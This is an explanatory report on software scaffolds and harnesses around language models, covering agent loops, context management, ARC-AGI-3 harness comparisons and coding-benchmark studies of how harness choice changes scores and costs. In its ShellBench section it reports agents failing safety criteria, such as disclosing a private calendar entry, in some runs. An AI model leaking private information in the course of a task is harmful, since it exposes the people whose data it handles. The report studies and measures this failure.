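# Scaffolding for neural networks: how structure around a model changes what it does and how reliably

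## What scaffolding around a neural network is

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Training sets the weights, and afterwards they normally stay fixed. The trained network only turns an input into an output. For a large language model, the kind of network behind chat assistants and coding agents, the input and output are text, though many models now accept images too.

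People rarely use such a network alone. Ordinary software prepares its input, acts on its output and calls it again. That software is the scaffold, or harness, and the network inside it is the base model. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026), a comparison of coding agents, starts from the observation that a language model only produces text, so another program has to read the files, run the commands and return the results. Engineers can also attach a small trained component, called an auxiliary module, to the network itself. The module supplies an extra input, reads the network's internal numbers or alters them. Scaffolds and modules usually leave the base model's weights unchanged.

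### One call to a model

A model call is one request to the model and the reply it generates. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how a call works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Software first converts the text of the request, called the prompt, into whole numbers called tokens. Each token stands for an entry in the model's vocabulary, often a word or part of a word. The model generates new tokens one at a time from the prompt's tokens, and the software converts the new tokens back into text.

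Nothing in this process changes the weights, so the model retains nothing from a call. If a user gives her name in one call and asks for it in the next, the model can use the name only if a program has included the first exchange in the second request. *Using the Messages API*, Anthropic's guide for developers who build on its Claude models, therefore tells them to send the whole conversation every time. Developers can also write the earlier replies in that history by hand instead of using Claude's. Anthropic is also testing a feature that stores the conversation on its servers, still outside the network, and deletes it at most an hour after its last use.

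The context window limits how much a program can send. It is the maximum number of tokens that one call can take into account, input and output together. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens for the company's flagship model, of which at most 922,000 may be input and 128,000 output. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, everything in the request counts towards the limit, including standing instructions, tool descriptions and tool results, and so does the reasoning that the model writes before its answer. The page also says that accuracy and recall decline as the window fills, so a scaffold has a reason to leave things out even when the window holds a million tokens.

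### One request, step by step

Suppose a programmer types "fix this failing test" into a coding agent. (A test is a short program that checks whether other code gives the expected result.) The scaffold builds the first prompt. In Codex, this prompt contains standing instructions, a list of tools, a message about which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, the current working directory, and finally the programmer's sentence.

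The prompt contains neither the test nor the code, so the model's first reply is probably a tool call rather than a fix. A tool call is structured text that names a tool and its arguments, such as the command that runs the test. The model cannot run anything itself, so the scaffold runs the command, appends the output, including the error message, to the prompt, and calls the model again. The second reply might request the contents of a source file, the third an edit to it, and the fourth another run of the test. Eventually the model replies without a tool call, giving only a message such as "I corrected the date comparison." The scaffold shows this message to the programmer and stops.

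This cycle is the agent loop, and an agent, in this sense, is a model plus the scaffold that lets it act. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026), a catalogue of design decisions mainly from one developer's harness, defines a step as a single request plus the tool runs that follow it, and a turn as everything between the user's message and the return of control to the user. One turn in Codex can include hundreds of tool calls.

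The prompt grows with every step, and the scaffold resends all of it each time, so the total number of tokens sent grows much faster than the prompt. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, the hundredth prompt is 200,000 tokens long, but the scaffold has by then sent about 10 million. Codex reduces the computation needed by only adding to the end of the prompt. Each new prompt therefore starts with an exact copy of the previous one, and the provider can reuse computation from the previous call. When the conversation nears a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, a step engineers call compaction.

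A turn normally ends with the model's final message. Joshi lists other ways it can end, including a person pressing Stop, a spending cap, a failure that retries cannot fix and a limit on steps (about 100 in his harness). In the bare loop, the final message ends the turn whether or not the test now passes, so someone has to add a check that it does.

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gave the alternation of reasoning and acting its name. Its main results came from PaLM-540B, a Google model with 540 billion weights, with no further training. The prompt contained a few worked examples in which a thought, an action and an observation followed one another. Formally, the agent at time *t* has a context *c_t*, made up of everything observed and done so far, and chooses an action from a set *A*. ReAct enlarges this set to *A ∪ L*, where *L* is the space of all text. An action from *L* is a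 thought, which has no effect on the outside world and brings back no observation. It is only added to the context, *c_{t+1} = (c_t, thought)*, where later steps can use it.

The results were mixed. On questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, ReAct with a simple search tool got 27.4% right, against 29.4% for chain of thought, in which the model writes out intermediate reasoning but looks nothing up. ReAct did better at checking factual claims, with 60.9% right against 56.3%. Searching mostly replaced one kind of error with another. In a sample of the Wikipedia answers that Yao and colleagues labelled by hand, invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of chain-of-thought failures and none of ReAct's, while faulty reasoning accounted for 16% of chain-of-thought failures and 47% of ReAct's. ReAct's gain was much larger in ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks,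 where its success rate was 34 percentage points above that of systems trained specifically for the game.

*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes the explanation. In its experiments on tasks such as ALFWorld, performance depended on how closely the worked examples resembled the task at hand, not on interleaving thought and action or on what the thoughts contained. Trivial changes to the examples, such as synonyms, were enough to disrupt the method. This is a serious objection to ReAct as a recipe for prompts, but a much weaker one to ReAct as a loop, because without some loop no search result would reach the model.

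### The parts of a scaffold

*Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) divides the scaffold into eight components, and *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent systems, divides it into six. The seven components below cover most of what is in both lists.

- Instructions: standing text that accompanies every request, such as a project's coding conventions.
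- Tools: the operations that a reply can request, and the code that carries them out.
- Context management: the rules for what stays in the context window, what the scaffold shortens and what it drops.
- Memory: notes, files or databases that outlast a single run, from which the scaffold can copy text back into a prompt.
- Permissions and sandbox: rules about which actions need a person's approval, and a technical barrier around the files and network addresses that a command can reach.
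- Orchestration: the order of the calls, the division of a task among several calls or models, and the stopping rule.
- Checking: tests and other verifiers (procedures outside the model that establish whether an answer or a step is correct), along with logs of what happened.

*The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* describes two ways to give a model tools. The scaffold can send a structured description of every operation, often through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for publishing such descriptions. These descriptions take up room in the context window on every call. Alternatively, the scaffold can offer little more than a command line and rely on what the model learned about ordinary programs in training, which works only for programs that the training data covered.

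Permissions and the sandbox share a line above, but Gertler and colleagues separate them with good reason, because either can fail while the other still works. A command inside an intact sandbox can still delete work that nobody authorised it to delete, and an approval rule can't stop a process that has already escaped the sandbox. A sandbox may also cover only some tools. The Codex sandbox applies only to Codex's own command-line tool, so tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits.

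The terminology is also unsettled. Hugging Face's glossary, *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), uses "scaffolding" for what the model works from (its instructions, tool descriptions and output format) and "harness" for the code that calls the model, handles its tool calls and ends the run. The glossary acknowledges that "harness" means the whole system in products such as Claude Code. Gertler and colleagues reject the distinction because a running harness keeps reassembling the scaffold's contents, so the two do not stay separate. This report also treats the words as synonyms.

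In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, Gai, Block and Risteski (2026) write *A[M]* for a procedure *A* that calls a model *M*. *A* can be any algorithm that treats *M* as an oracle, meaning that it uses the model's answers without looking inside it. The agent loop is one such procedure. A much simpler one, used as a baseline in the ReAct experiments, asks the model the same question 21 times and returns the most common answer. It has no tools or memory, yet it raised chain of thought's score from 29.4% to 33.4% on the Wikipedia questions. *M* need not be a large language model. In some of the experiments by Gai and colleagues, *M* is a network with about 680,000 weights that suggests moves in a box-pushing puzzle, and *A* is a search algorithm.

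Comparing *A[M]* with *B[M]* tests two scaffolds on one model, while comparing *A[M]* with *A[N]* tests two models in one scaffold. A comparison of *A[M]* with *B[N]* cannot separate the effect of the scaffold from the effect of the model. Reported scores for the same model can differ several-fold between harnesses.

### Modules attached to the network

A scaffold handles what goes into the network and what comes out. An auxiliary module works with what lies between. A network computes in stages, called layers. If *h_0* is the list of numbers that represents the input, the first layer computes a new list *h_1* from it, the second computes *h_2* from *h_1*, and so on to the output:

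*h_k = f_k(h_{k−1}; W_k)*

*W_k* stands for the weights of layer *k*, and the lists *h_k* are the activations. The weights are the same for every input, but the activations are computed anew each time, so the word "bank" produces different numbers in a sentence about rivers than in one about loans. Freezing the weights means holding every *W_k* constant while training only the parameters of something attached to the network.

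A module can add an input or a skill. For example, it can convert a picture into lists of numbers in the same format as those that represent words, so that a model trained only on text can process it. A module can also read the network's internal state. For example, a small classifier can use the activations of one layer to estimate whether a conversation is about making weapons, without changing the network's computation. Other modules change the internal state. The simplest version replaces the state *h_k* with *h_k + αv*, where *v* is a list of numbers associated with some property of the text, such as formality, and *α* sets the strength. The later layers then compute from the changed state, which changes the output.

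Anyone who can send requests to a model can write a scaffold for it, but adding a module requires access to the running network or a provider willing to attach the module.

### Where the boundary runs

Fine-tuning isn't scaffolding, because it trains the base model further and changes its weights. This replaces *M* with a new model *M′*, while the scaffold can remain exactly as it was. An article by AISafety.info, an introductory website about AI safety, also excludes fine-tuning from the usual meaning of "scaffolding", along with activation steering. A bare prompt isn't scaffolding either, because the model replies once to text a person typed and no software does anything with the reply.

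A fixed system prompt, the instructions a developer places ahead of every conversation, is harder to classify. Hugging Face counts it as scaffolding, and Guo and colleagues accept that one prompt around one model can work as a "lightweight agent". There is a formal case for this, since a program that puts a text *p* in front of the user's message *x* and calls the model once computes *M(p + x)*, which makes it a procedure that calls *M*. But it is about the smallest such procedure possible, because it keeps no state, runs no tools and makes no second call. It seems most sensible to call the system prompt part of a scaffold and keep the word "scaffold" for software that also acts on the model's replies. The distinction matters for control, because an instruction such as "Ask before deleting files" only influences what the model writes, while a permission rule in code blocks the deletion command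 even if the model produces it.

The other awkward case is a model trained inside its own scaffold. Gertler and colleagues acknowledge that developers now do this and that it blurs the boundary between model and scaffold, and Guo and colleagues describe planning, tool use and recovery from errors moving into the weights. In an early example from the ReAct paper, a version of PaLM with 8 billion weights, fine-tuned on 3,000 successful ReAct transcripts, outperformed every prompting method that the researchers tried on the 62-billion-weight version. The classification still works, because *M′* includes whatever training has put into the weights and *A* includes whatever a programmer can edit without retraining. But comparisons between scaffolds become less fair. If developers trained *M′* inside *A*, a test of *A[M′]* against *B[M′]* favours *A*, and *B* may score poorly more because *M′* was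 not trained in it than because it is badly designed.

### Where the word comes from

AISafety.info explains that the metaphor comes from the structures put up around a building, and says the origin of its use in AI is unclear. It cites *PromptChainer* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022), which describes a visual tool for linking prompts into chains, as an early example for language models.

Scaffolding on a building site comes down when the work is finished, and teachers use the word for support that they withdraw as a pupil becomes able to manage alone. An older usage in language-processing research also meant temporary support. *Frame-Semantic Parsing with Softmax-Margin Segmental RNNs and a Syntactic Scaffold* (2017) trained a network to work out the roles that phrases play in a sentence, and added a side task, finding grammatical units, that served only to improve learning and was dropped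 at prediction time. *Syntactic Scaffolds for Semantic Structures* (2018) developed the idea and stressed that the finished system needed no more computation to run than one trained without the side task. *Structural Guidance for Transformer Language Models* (2021) applied it to the type of network behind current language models by adding an extra prediction layer during training. That layer resembles an auxiliary module, except that the network's own weights changed along with it and the researchers discarded it at the end. The scaffold around a coding agent, by contrast, stays in place and runs on every request.

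## Memory between steps: one model, two harnesses on ARC-AGI-3

In September 2026 ARC Prize, a nonprofit that publishes AI benchmarks, reported results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses on ARC-AGI-3, the nonprofit's collection of unfamiliar games. The model scored at most 62.7% in one harness and at most 99.9% in the other. The harnesses differ mainly in what they keep from one model call to the next.

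### The games and the score

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes turn-based games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. A player has up to five keys and an undo button, and can click on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or what counts as winning. The first level is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. ARC Prize tried each game on ten members of the public and kept it only if at least two of them finished every level.

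The score measures how few actions a player needs. *VISTA* (2026), a paper about another harness for these games, gives the formula for one level as

*S = min(1.15, (h/a)²)*

where *a* is the model's number of actions and *h* is roughly the median number among people who finished the level. An unfinished level scores zero. A model that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Reasoning and tool calls are free, because only moves in the game count as actions. Later levels weigh more, and a game's score cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so a model that finishes three levels out of five gets at most 6/15, or 40%.

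ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games and 110 hidden ones. ARC Prize tests commercial models on 55 of the hidden games, the semi-private set, and reserves the other 55 for a competition. Scores from different sets are not comparable, and it is unclear which sets are harder. The benchmark's paper describes the public games as easier, but ARC Prize describes them as harder than the semi-private ones in its current testing policy.

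### What each harness carries forward

On a puzzle, the private reasoning a model generates before it replies may contain most of the useful work, such as a guess about what a key does, a test of that guess and a plan for the next ten moves. The reply itself can be just the name of a key.

ARC Prize's Standard harness carries the model's reply into the next turn but drops its reasoning. The instructions cover this in one sentence: "Your entire reply will be carried to the next turn." A model can therefore preserve a conclusion only by writing it in the reply. Astra wrote these notes in its own dense shorthand. One note in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", which describes a sequence of changes to two coloured mechanisms.

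The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features in the model maker's own service. For Astra, it passes the model's private reasoning back to it at the next call, in a form that ARC Prize cannot read. It also uses compaction, which replaces a long history with a summary, as Codex does.

Let *f_t* be the picture of the game at step *t*, *r_t* the private reasoning and *y_t* the reply. The context for the next step is then

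Standard: *c_{t+1} = truncate(c_t, y_t, f_{t+1})*

Provider Adapter: *c_{t+1} = compact(c_t, r_t, y_t, f_{t+1})*

Truncation deletes the oldest messages once the history passes a limit, which was 175,000 characters in the official harness that OpenAI examined in July 2026. One picture has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the history holds at most about 42 pictures, while a game can run to hundreds of moves. The model loses the early experiments from which it learned what the keys do, along with any notes it wrote then and did not repeat.

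### OpenAI's experiment

OpenAI began investigating the harness because GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, had scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when researchers enabled retained reasoning and compaction. The model also generated about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates from ARC Prize's logs that the average human tester scored 48%.

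The drop in tokens is the best clue to the cause. The model reasoned less per action, which OpenAI attributes to its no longer having to interpret the game from scratch every turn. If the harness had only given the model more room to think, output should have gone up. OpenAI published a single score for the two settings together, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. OpenAI also ran the test itself, on the public games, and had an obvious interest in a higher score.

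ARC Prize's earlier *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* treated similar failures as weaknesses of the models. It drew on 160 replays and reasoning traces, all from models that scored below 1%. In one game, GPT-5.5 identified the right mechanism, a mirror effect, but then compared the game to Tetris, Frogger and Pong without settling on anything. A model that lost its reasoning after every move might well behave this way. In another game, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 finished the first level with a wrong theory of what a click does and kept that theory through the second. Lost memory is a poor explanation for this error, because something carried it from step to step.

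### Astra under both harnesses

ARC Prize then ran Astra on the semi-private games at six reasoning-effort settings, which control how much private reasoning the model generates before it replies.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
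| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |

With the Standard harness, raising Astra's reasoning effort from low to maximum adds 45 percentage points to its score. With the Provider Adapter, all six scores are within 3.2 points of each other, and Astra with no reasoning effort scores 34 points higher than it does at maximum effort with the Standard harness.

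A toy calculation shows why lost memory would produce this pattern. Suppose the model needs one rule of the game to move correctly, and can work it out from what it sees with probability *p* at each step. If nothing carries over, the model has to work out the rule every time, and the chance of 20 correct moves in a row is *p*²⁰. This is 12% for *p* = 0.9 and 82% for *p* = 0.99, so a little extra effort per step makes a large difference. If conclusions carry over, one success is enough, and even with *p* = 0.5 the model has the rule within five steps 97% of the time. The Standard harness lies somewhere between these extremes because notes preserve part of what the model has worked out, but much of the extra effort that improves results there still goes into solving the same problem again.

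The costs fit this account. More effort per step made runs cheaper overall in the Provider Adapter, and maximum effort gave the cheapest run in the Standard harness too, plausibly because weak play takes more moves and each move requires another call that resends the history. Among the 167 combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved in both harnesses, the Provider Adapter used 49% fewer tokens.

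One row of the table is harder to explain, because Astra did twice as well in the Standard harness with no reasoning effort as with low effort. Perhaps without private reasoning the model does more of its working in the visible reply, which the harness keeps, while at low effort it reasons briefly in private and loses the result. The table can't confirm this, and ARC Prize runs each configuration only once, so chance may account for some of the difference.

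A model that already scores 97% without any reasoning effort has almost no room to improve with more, so effort might matter again on harder games even with memory intact. Memory alone is also not enough for a high score. GPT-5.6 Sol, which also had retained reasoning and compaction, reached only 38.3%, though that was on the public games.

Differences this large are unusual. Liu and Han (2026) found in *What Does a Harness Buy?* that, on coding tasks, swapping one production harness for another changed about as many outcomes as rerunning the same harness.

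### A tight window in a coding agent

Agents can run out of memory in ordinary work too. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, tested a coding agent on 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs that uses each project's tests to check fixes. The agent used the open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B with a context window of only 20,480 tokens. The control harness kept the whole conversation and stopped when it no longer fit. The other harness began shortening old tool results once the window was half full. It left the newest four untouched and kept only the beginning and end of each older one, under a length limit that halved each time the result's age doubled. In one run, it cut a result from 26,684 characters to 512.

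The number of solved tasks rose from 43 to 72. The same settings helped three other models, with Devstral rising from 22 to 53, Qwen3.8 from 32 to 54 and Nemotron from 16 to 25. The benefit shrank as the window grew. With 43,008 tokens, Qwen3.6 solved 76 tasks in the control condition and 87 with shortening. With 262,144 tokens, everything fitted without shortening, and it solved 102 and 101.

Lewis's experiment cannot isolate the effect of context management, because the second condition also included a detector that alerted the model when it was repeating a failed step, and safeguards against some predictable command errors. The agent also did far more work in that condition, with 80.7 million prompt tokens against 37.8 million, because the control runs so often ended early. Each task ran only once per condition, and coding agents' results vary between runs. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka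 (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, cite an earlier study in which single-run scores on the full 500-task benchmark moved by 2.2 to 6.0 points between identical runs. The noise would be larger with Lewis's 169 tasks, but it is unlikely to explain a gain of 17 points, with 34 tasks solved only in the second condition and 5 only in the control.

Lewis's harness never shortens the model's own replies, but it discards raw output that the model can get again by rerunning a command. The Standard harness on ARC-AGI-3 keeps dozens of pictures of the board and discards the model's reasoning about them. That seems the worse choice when the next decision depends on what the model has already worked out.

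### Near-perfect scores for Claude Opus 5

Several companies have reported still larger jumps with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, whose official score is 30.16%. *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* describes one such run by the makers of Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit for building agents. Their harness wrote every board to a log file and gave the model a command line, so it could search the whole history and write programs to analyse it. The model wrote 734 scripts during the run.

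The run covered 25 games. *Schema* (2026), a paper on a rival harness, explains that outside researchers can obtain only the 25 public games, so the 99.95% and the official 30.16% come from different sets of games. Strands Agents reports no verification by ARC Prize. ARC Prize has released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves, to show how little a public score can prove. Strands Agents presents its harness as the one developers use every day, but the published code includes tools from PRO-LONG, a research harness whose designers tested it on these games. The result is reasonable evidence that Opus 5 can finish the public games with a searchable record and a programming environment, but it doesn't measure how much the harness added to the official score. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says Opus 5 cleared every level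 with an Nvidia harness, but it doesn't identify the set of games or mention any verification, so that claim is even weaker evidence.

### Which score belongs to the model

ARC Prize bases its case for a minimal common interface partly on its own experiment. It hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games and then tried the harnesses on the rest. With a harness from Duke, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. A score like 97.1% may mostly reflect what the harness's designers knew. Human participants at the testing centre get no such help, and ARC Prize thinks a generally intelligent system should not need it either. A common interface also makes different companies' models comparable.

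This is a strong argument against harnesses designed for particular games, but retained reasoning and compaction contain no knowledge of any game, and OpenAI uses both in ChatGPT and Codex. OpenAI says it trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available. The Standard harness therefore takes away Astra's memory and also puts it in a situation unlike its training, and that unfamiliarity may account for some of the 37-point gap. The comparison with people can also support retaining the model's reasoning, since human testers can remember their plans between moves.

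François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, has accepted much of this. Quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out harnesses made for the benchmark but allows general settings open to every user of a company's service. He sees "a potential parity issue" when companies use different settings, but considers it tolerable if they report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes results from both harnesses, labelled separately.

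That seems right, because neither number describes a model on its own. *ARC-AGI-3* presents the official test as one without a harness, but a loop that sends instructions, drops reasoning and truncates history is a harness too. The common interface is better for comparing Astra with an older model. After the launch, many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although those scores came from different harnesses. The Next Web pointed out that the like-for-like figures are 62.7% and 7.8%. The Provider Adapter is more informative for developers who want to know what Astra can do in a product, since they can switch on the same features.

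## Swapping the harness on coding and everyday tasks

The 37-point gap on ARC-AGI-3 was between a harness that drops the model's reasoning after every move and one that keeps it. People doing programming or office work mostly choose between finished harnesses that all keep a usable history. Published estimates of how much swapping harnesses changes scores with the same model range from nothing measurable to 28 percentage points. Some of that spread is real, and some comes from what the studies compared and how they counted.

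### Commands built for a model

*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) made the early case for engineering the harness, arguing that a command line designed for people suits a language model badly. Printing a long file fills the context window, and a text replacement can go wrong without any sign. The developers therefore wrote a small set of commands for the model. A viewer showed 100 lines of a file at a time. An edit command replaced a range of lines, displayed the result and ran a linter, which detects syntax errors, so that the harness could reject edits that broke the code. The search commands returned a short list of matches and prompted the model to narrow its query when there were too many.

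On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real bugs from open-source Python projects, GPT-4 Turbo solved 18.0% with these commands and 11.0% with a plain shell. The developers then changed one component at a time. The score fell to 10.3% without the edit command and to 15.0% with the edit command but no linter. Showing whole files gave 12.7%, and showing only 30 lines gave 14.3%. Removing the search commands lowered the score only to 15.7%, but a search tool that stepped through the matches one by one lowered it further, to 12.0%, because the model tended to work through every match and use up its budget.

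A later harness from the same project, mini-SWE-agent, gives the model only a shell. It has become a common baseline and often performs as well as far more complex products.

### Evidence for large effects

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three scaffolds on 139 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that requires browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. The first scaffold was the plain ReAct loop. The second prompted the model in three roles: a planner to divide the task, an actor to carry out the parts and a rater to decide whether the work was finished. The third had the model write a plan without using tools, then carry it out from a fresh prompt.

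On the harder of the two levels tested, Claude Opus 4.7 answered 56% correctly in the ReAct loop and 84% in the three-role scaffold. This 28-point gap excludes runs that a fault in Anthropic's service interrupted, nearly all of them in the two planning scaffolds. Counting those runs as failures cuts the gap to 14 points. The true gap is probably between 14 and 28 points, since the lower figure would be right if every interrupted run would have failed, and the higher if they would have gone as well as the rest.

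The scaffolds also had different tools. The ReAct loop had a web browser, while the two planning scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor. In Starace's statistical model, both planning scaffolds helped Opus by nearly the same amount compared with ReAct, and the search tool may account for much of that improvement. Starace also ran every model with its private reasoning switched off, which may have made a written plan more helpful.

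Other models responded differently. On the harder level, GPT-5.5's best and worst scaffolds were only 6 points apart. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on that level with the scaffold that plans first and then executes, which scored 86.0% and was also the cheapest. With the same scaffold on the easier level, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 22.6%, 23 points below its best.

In *Just a Wrapper? How Much Do Scaffolds Matter?* (2026), Gundlach, Brown and colleagues used data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public index that records the accuracy and cost of agents on eight benchmarks, including GAIA, a small version of SWE-bench Verified and several sets of scientific programming tasks. The leaderboard typically runs each model in a specialist scaffold associated with the benchmark and in a generalist one, where the model takes every action by writing Python code. In the most extreme cases, moving from the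 generalist scaffold to the specialist one gave the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the price of a given level of performance usually falls about tenfold a year, so a saving of that size equals roughly two years of progress.

They also asked whether models or scaffolds explain more of the variation in accuracy at a given price. They converted each accuracy *p* to log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, and predicted it from the logarithm of the price and the benchmark used. These two predictors explained about 52% of the variation. Adding the scaffold as a third predictor improved the prediction more than adding the model did.

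Gundlach and colleagues caution that their comparisons are relative to one generalist scaffold, and that a weaker baseline without tools would have made every alternative look better. They also note that most of the specialist scaffolds appear on only one benchmark, so the regression cannot fully separate a good scaffold from an easy set of tasks, and that some may fit their own benchmark too closely to work elsewhere. Price also confounds the comparison between models and scaffolds. Stronger models usually cost more, so a regression that accounts for price first counts some of the model's effect as an effect of price. The hundredfold savings show that a poor match between scaffold and task can waste a great deal of money, but the evidence for ranking scaffolds above models is weak.

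### What a rerun changes

Two equally good harnesses, each run once on the same 45 tasks with the same model, will still produce some different outcomes, because the model samples its text partly at random and small early differences grow over a long run. Liu and Han call a task whose outcome changes between two runs a flip. They found about six flips between two runs of an identical setup on 45 hard programming tasks.

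If chance alone decides which run wins each flip, the six flips behave like coin tosses. They split three and three only 31% of the time. In 14 of the 64 possible sequences, or 22%, the split is at least five to one, which puts one harness ahead by four or more tasks, or at least 9 points, even though the two are equally good. A team that had not rerun either harness could easily report that lead as an improvement.

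For *n* tasks, of which a share *f* flips at random, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of about

*σ = √(f/n)*

With *f* at 13%, this is 5.4 points for 45 tasks, 2.1 for 300 and 1.7 for 445. If GPT-4 Turbo's outcomes flipped at a similar rate, a rerun could have produced the 2.3-point loss that *SWE-agent* reported without search commands, but is unlikely to have produced the 7.7-point loss without the edit command.

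Larger task sets reduce this problem but don't eliminate it. Liu and Han ran the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash twice in each of three harnesses on 445 tasks from SWE-bench Verified.

| | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| First run | 82.7% | 82.7% | 82.9% |
| Second run | 84.0% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

Over both runs, mini-SWE-agent trails OpenCode by 1.8 points, which is not statistically significant. The first run alone suggests that the harness makes no difference, while in the second the gap is 3.4 points and statistically significant.

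### Evidence for small effects

Liu and Han ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode on the 45 hard tasks, using reruns in the same harness as the baseline for every comparison. Rerunning the same harness changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, swapping the harness also changed 13%, and swapping the model changed 26%. The edited files showed a similar pattern. On a scale where 1 means identical sets of files, the overlap was 0.80 between runs in the same harness, 0.79 between runs in different harnesses and 0.74 between runs with different models.

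Claude Code sends 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step, while mini-SWE-agent sends 800. Yet their average scores differed by only 0.2 points across the four models that ran on the larger task set, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to +1.2. Removing the file-editing tools from Claude Code left Claude Opus 5 within one task of its usual score on the 45 hard tasks, whereas GPT-4 Turbo had solved over 40% fewer tasks without its edit command.

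One exception was Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set, where OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points. The likely cause is a limit on the length of a single reply. When a reply reached the limit, Claude Code told the model to continue, but OpenCode did not. 34 of OpenCode's attempts ended this way, and all but one of those failed. Raising the limit increased successes on the affected tasks from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts, which fits this explanation but could be chance. Another exception was DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks, where OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points over two runs.

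Costs varied more between harnesses than scores did. On the hard tasks, the most expensive harness cost 3 to 4 times as much as the cheapest with GLM-5.3-Flash, but only 8% more with Claude Opus 5.5. A short preamble did not guarantee a low cost. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the lightest harness, mini-SWE-agent, used the most tokens because each step resends the growing history, and it took 141 steps compared with Claude Code's 104.

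*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested work outside programming, such as choosing a restaurant or handling a bill. The researchers based 100 tasks on more than 10 million requests to personal assistants and placed each task in a workspace with a median of 188 files, some outdated or contradictory. Twelve models ran in five harnesses at three levels of reasoning effort, with three attempts each. One combination was missing, leaving 53,100 runs in November 2026. The models' average pass rates ranged from 18.8% for GPT-6 Luna to 62.5% for GPT-6 Astra, while the harness averages ranged only from 42.9% for Claude Code to 45.2% for OpenClaw. Several of the researchers maintain OpenClaw, which is a reason to distrust a win for it, but it led the next harness, Pi, by only 0.01 percentage points.

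The grading was strict, so differences in score between harnesses partly reflect how completely the final message reports the work. In the restaurant task, 522 of 531 attempts chose the right venue, but only 152 passed, mostly because the others didn't name the files behind the recommendation. GPT-6.1 Sol failed for this reason alone in eight of nine attempts in Codex and in one of nine in OpenClaw. When Koc and colleagues rescored all runs without the criteria on naming sources and avoiding outdated information, Codex moved from fourth place to first.

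*ShellBench* also has safety criteria, such as not disclosing a private calendar entry. Agents failed at least one of these criteria in 15.7% of runs. The rate was 9.4% for GPT-6 Astra, 9.7% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 24.4% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Of the attempts that met every correctness criterion, 9.9% still failed on safety. Across the eleven models that ran in every harness, the model accounted for 75.5% of the variation in safety failures and the harness for 4.7%. Claude Code had the highest failure rate, 3.0 points above Codex, but the gap fell to half a point among runs that produced files. These figures are rough measures of harm. Six of the ten most-failed safety criteria in the tasks chosen for public release count an answer as unsafe if it leaves something out, and human reviewers confirmed only 10 of the 17 safety failures they checked. The automated judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, was also one of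 the models under test.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) compares three open-weight models in three harnesses on a repaired set of 642 programming tasks. The gap between the best and worst harness was 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling, which scored 84.1% in Pi and 91.6% in OpenCode. Dan and colleagues attribute 0.3% of the variance in outcomes to the harness and 2.7% to the model. Token use again varied more than accuracy for one model, Kimi K3, which used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent.

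### Reading the variance figures

| Data | Model | Harness | Particular pairings |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ShellBench*, eleven models | 95.7% | 0.36% | 4.0% |
| *ShellBench*, best five models | 65.6% | 16.5% | 17.9% |
| *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, three models | 2.65% | 0.29% | 0.36% |

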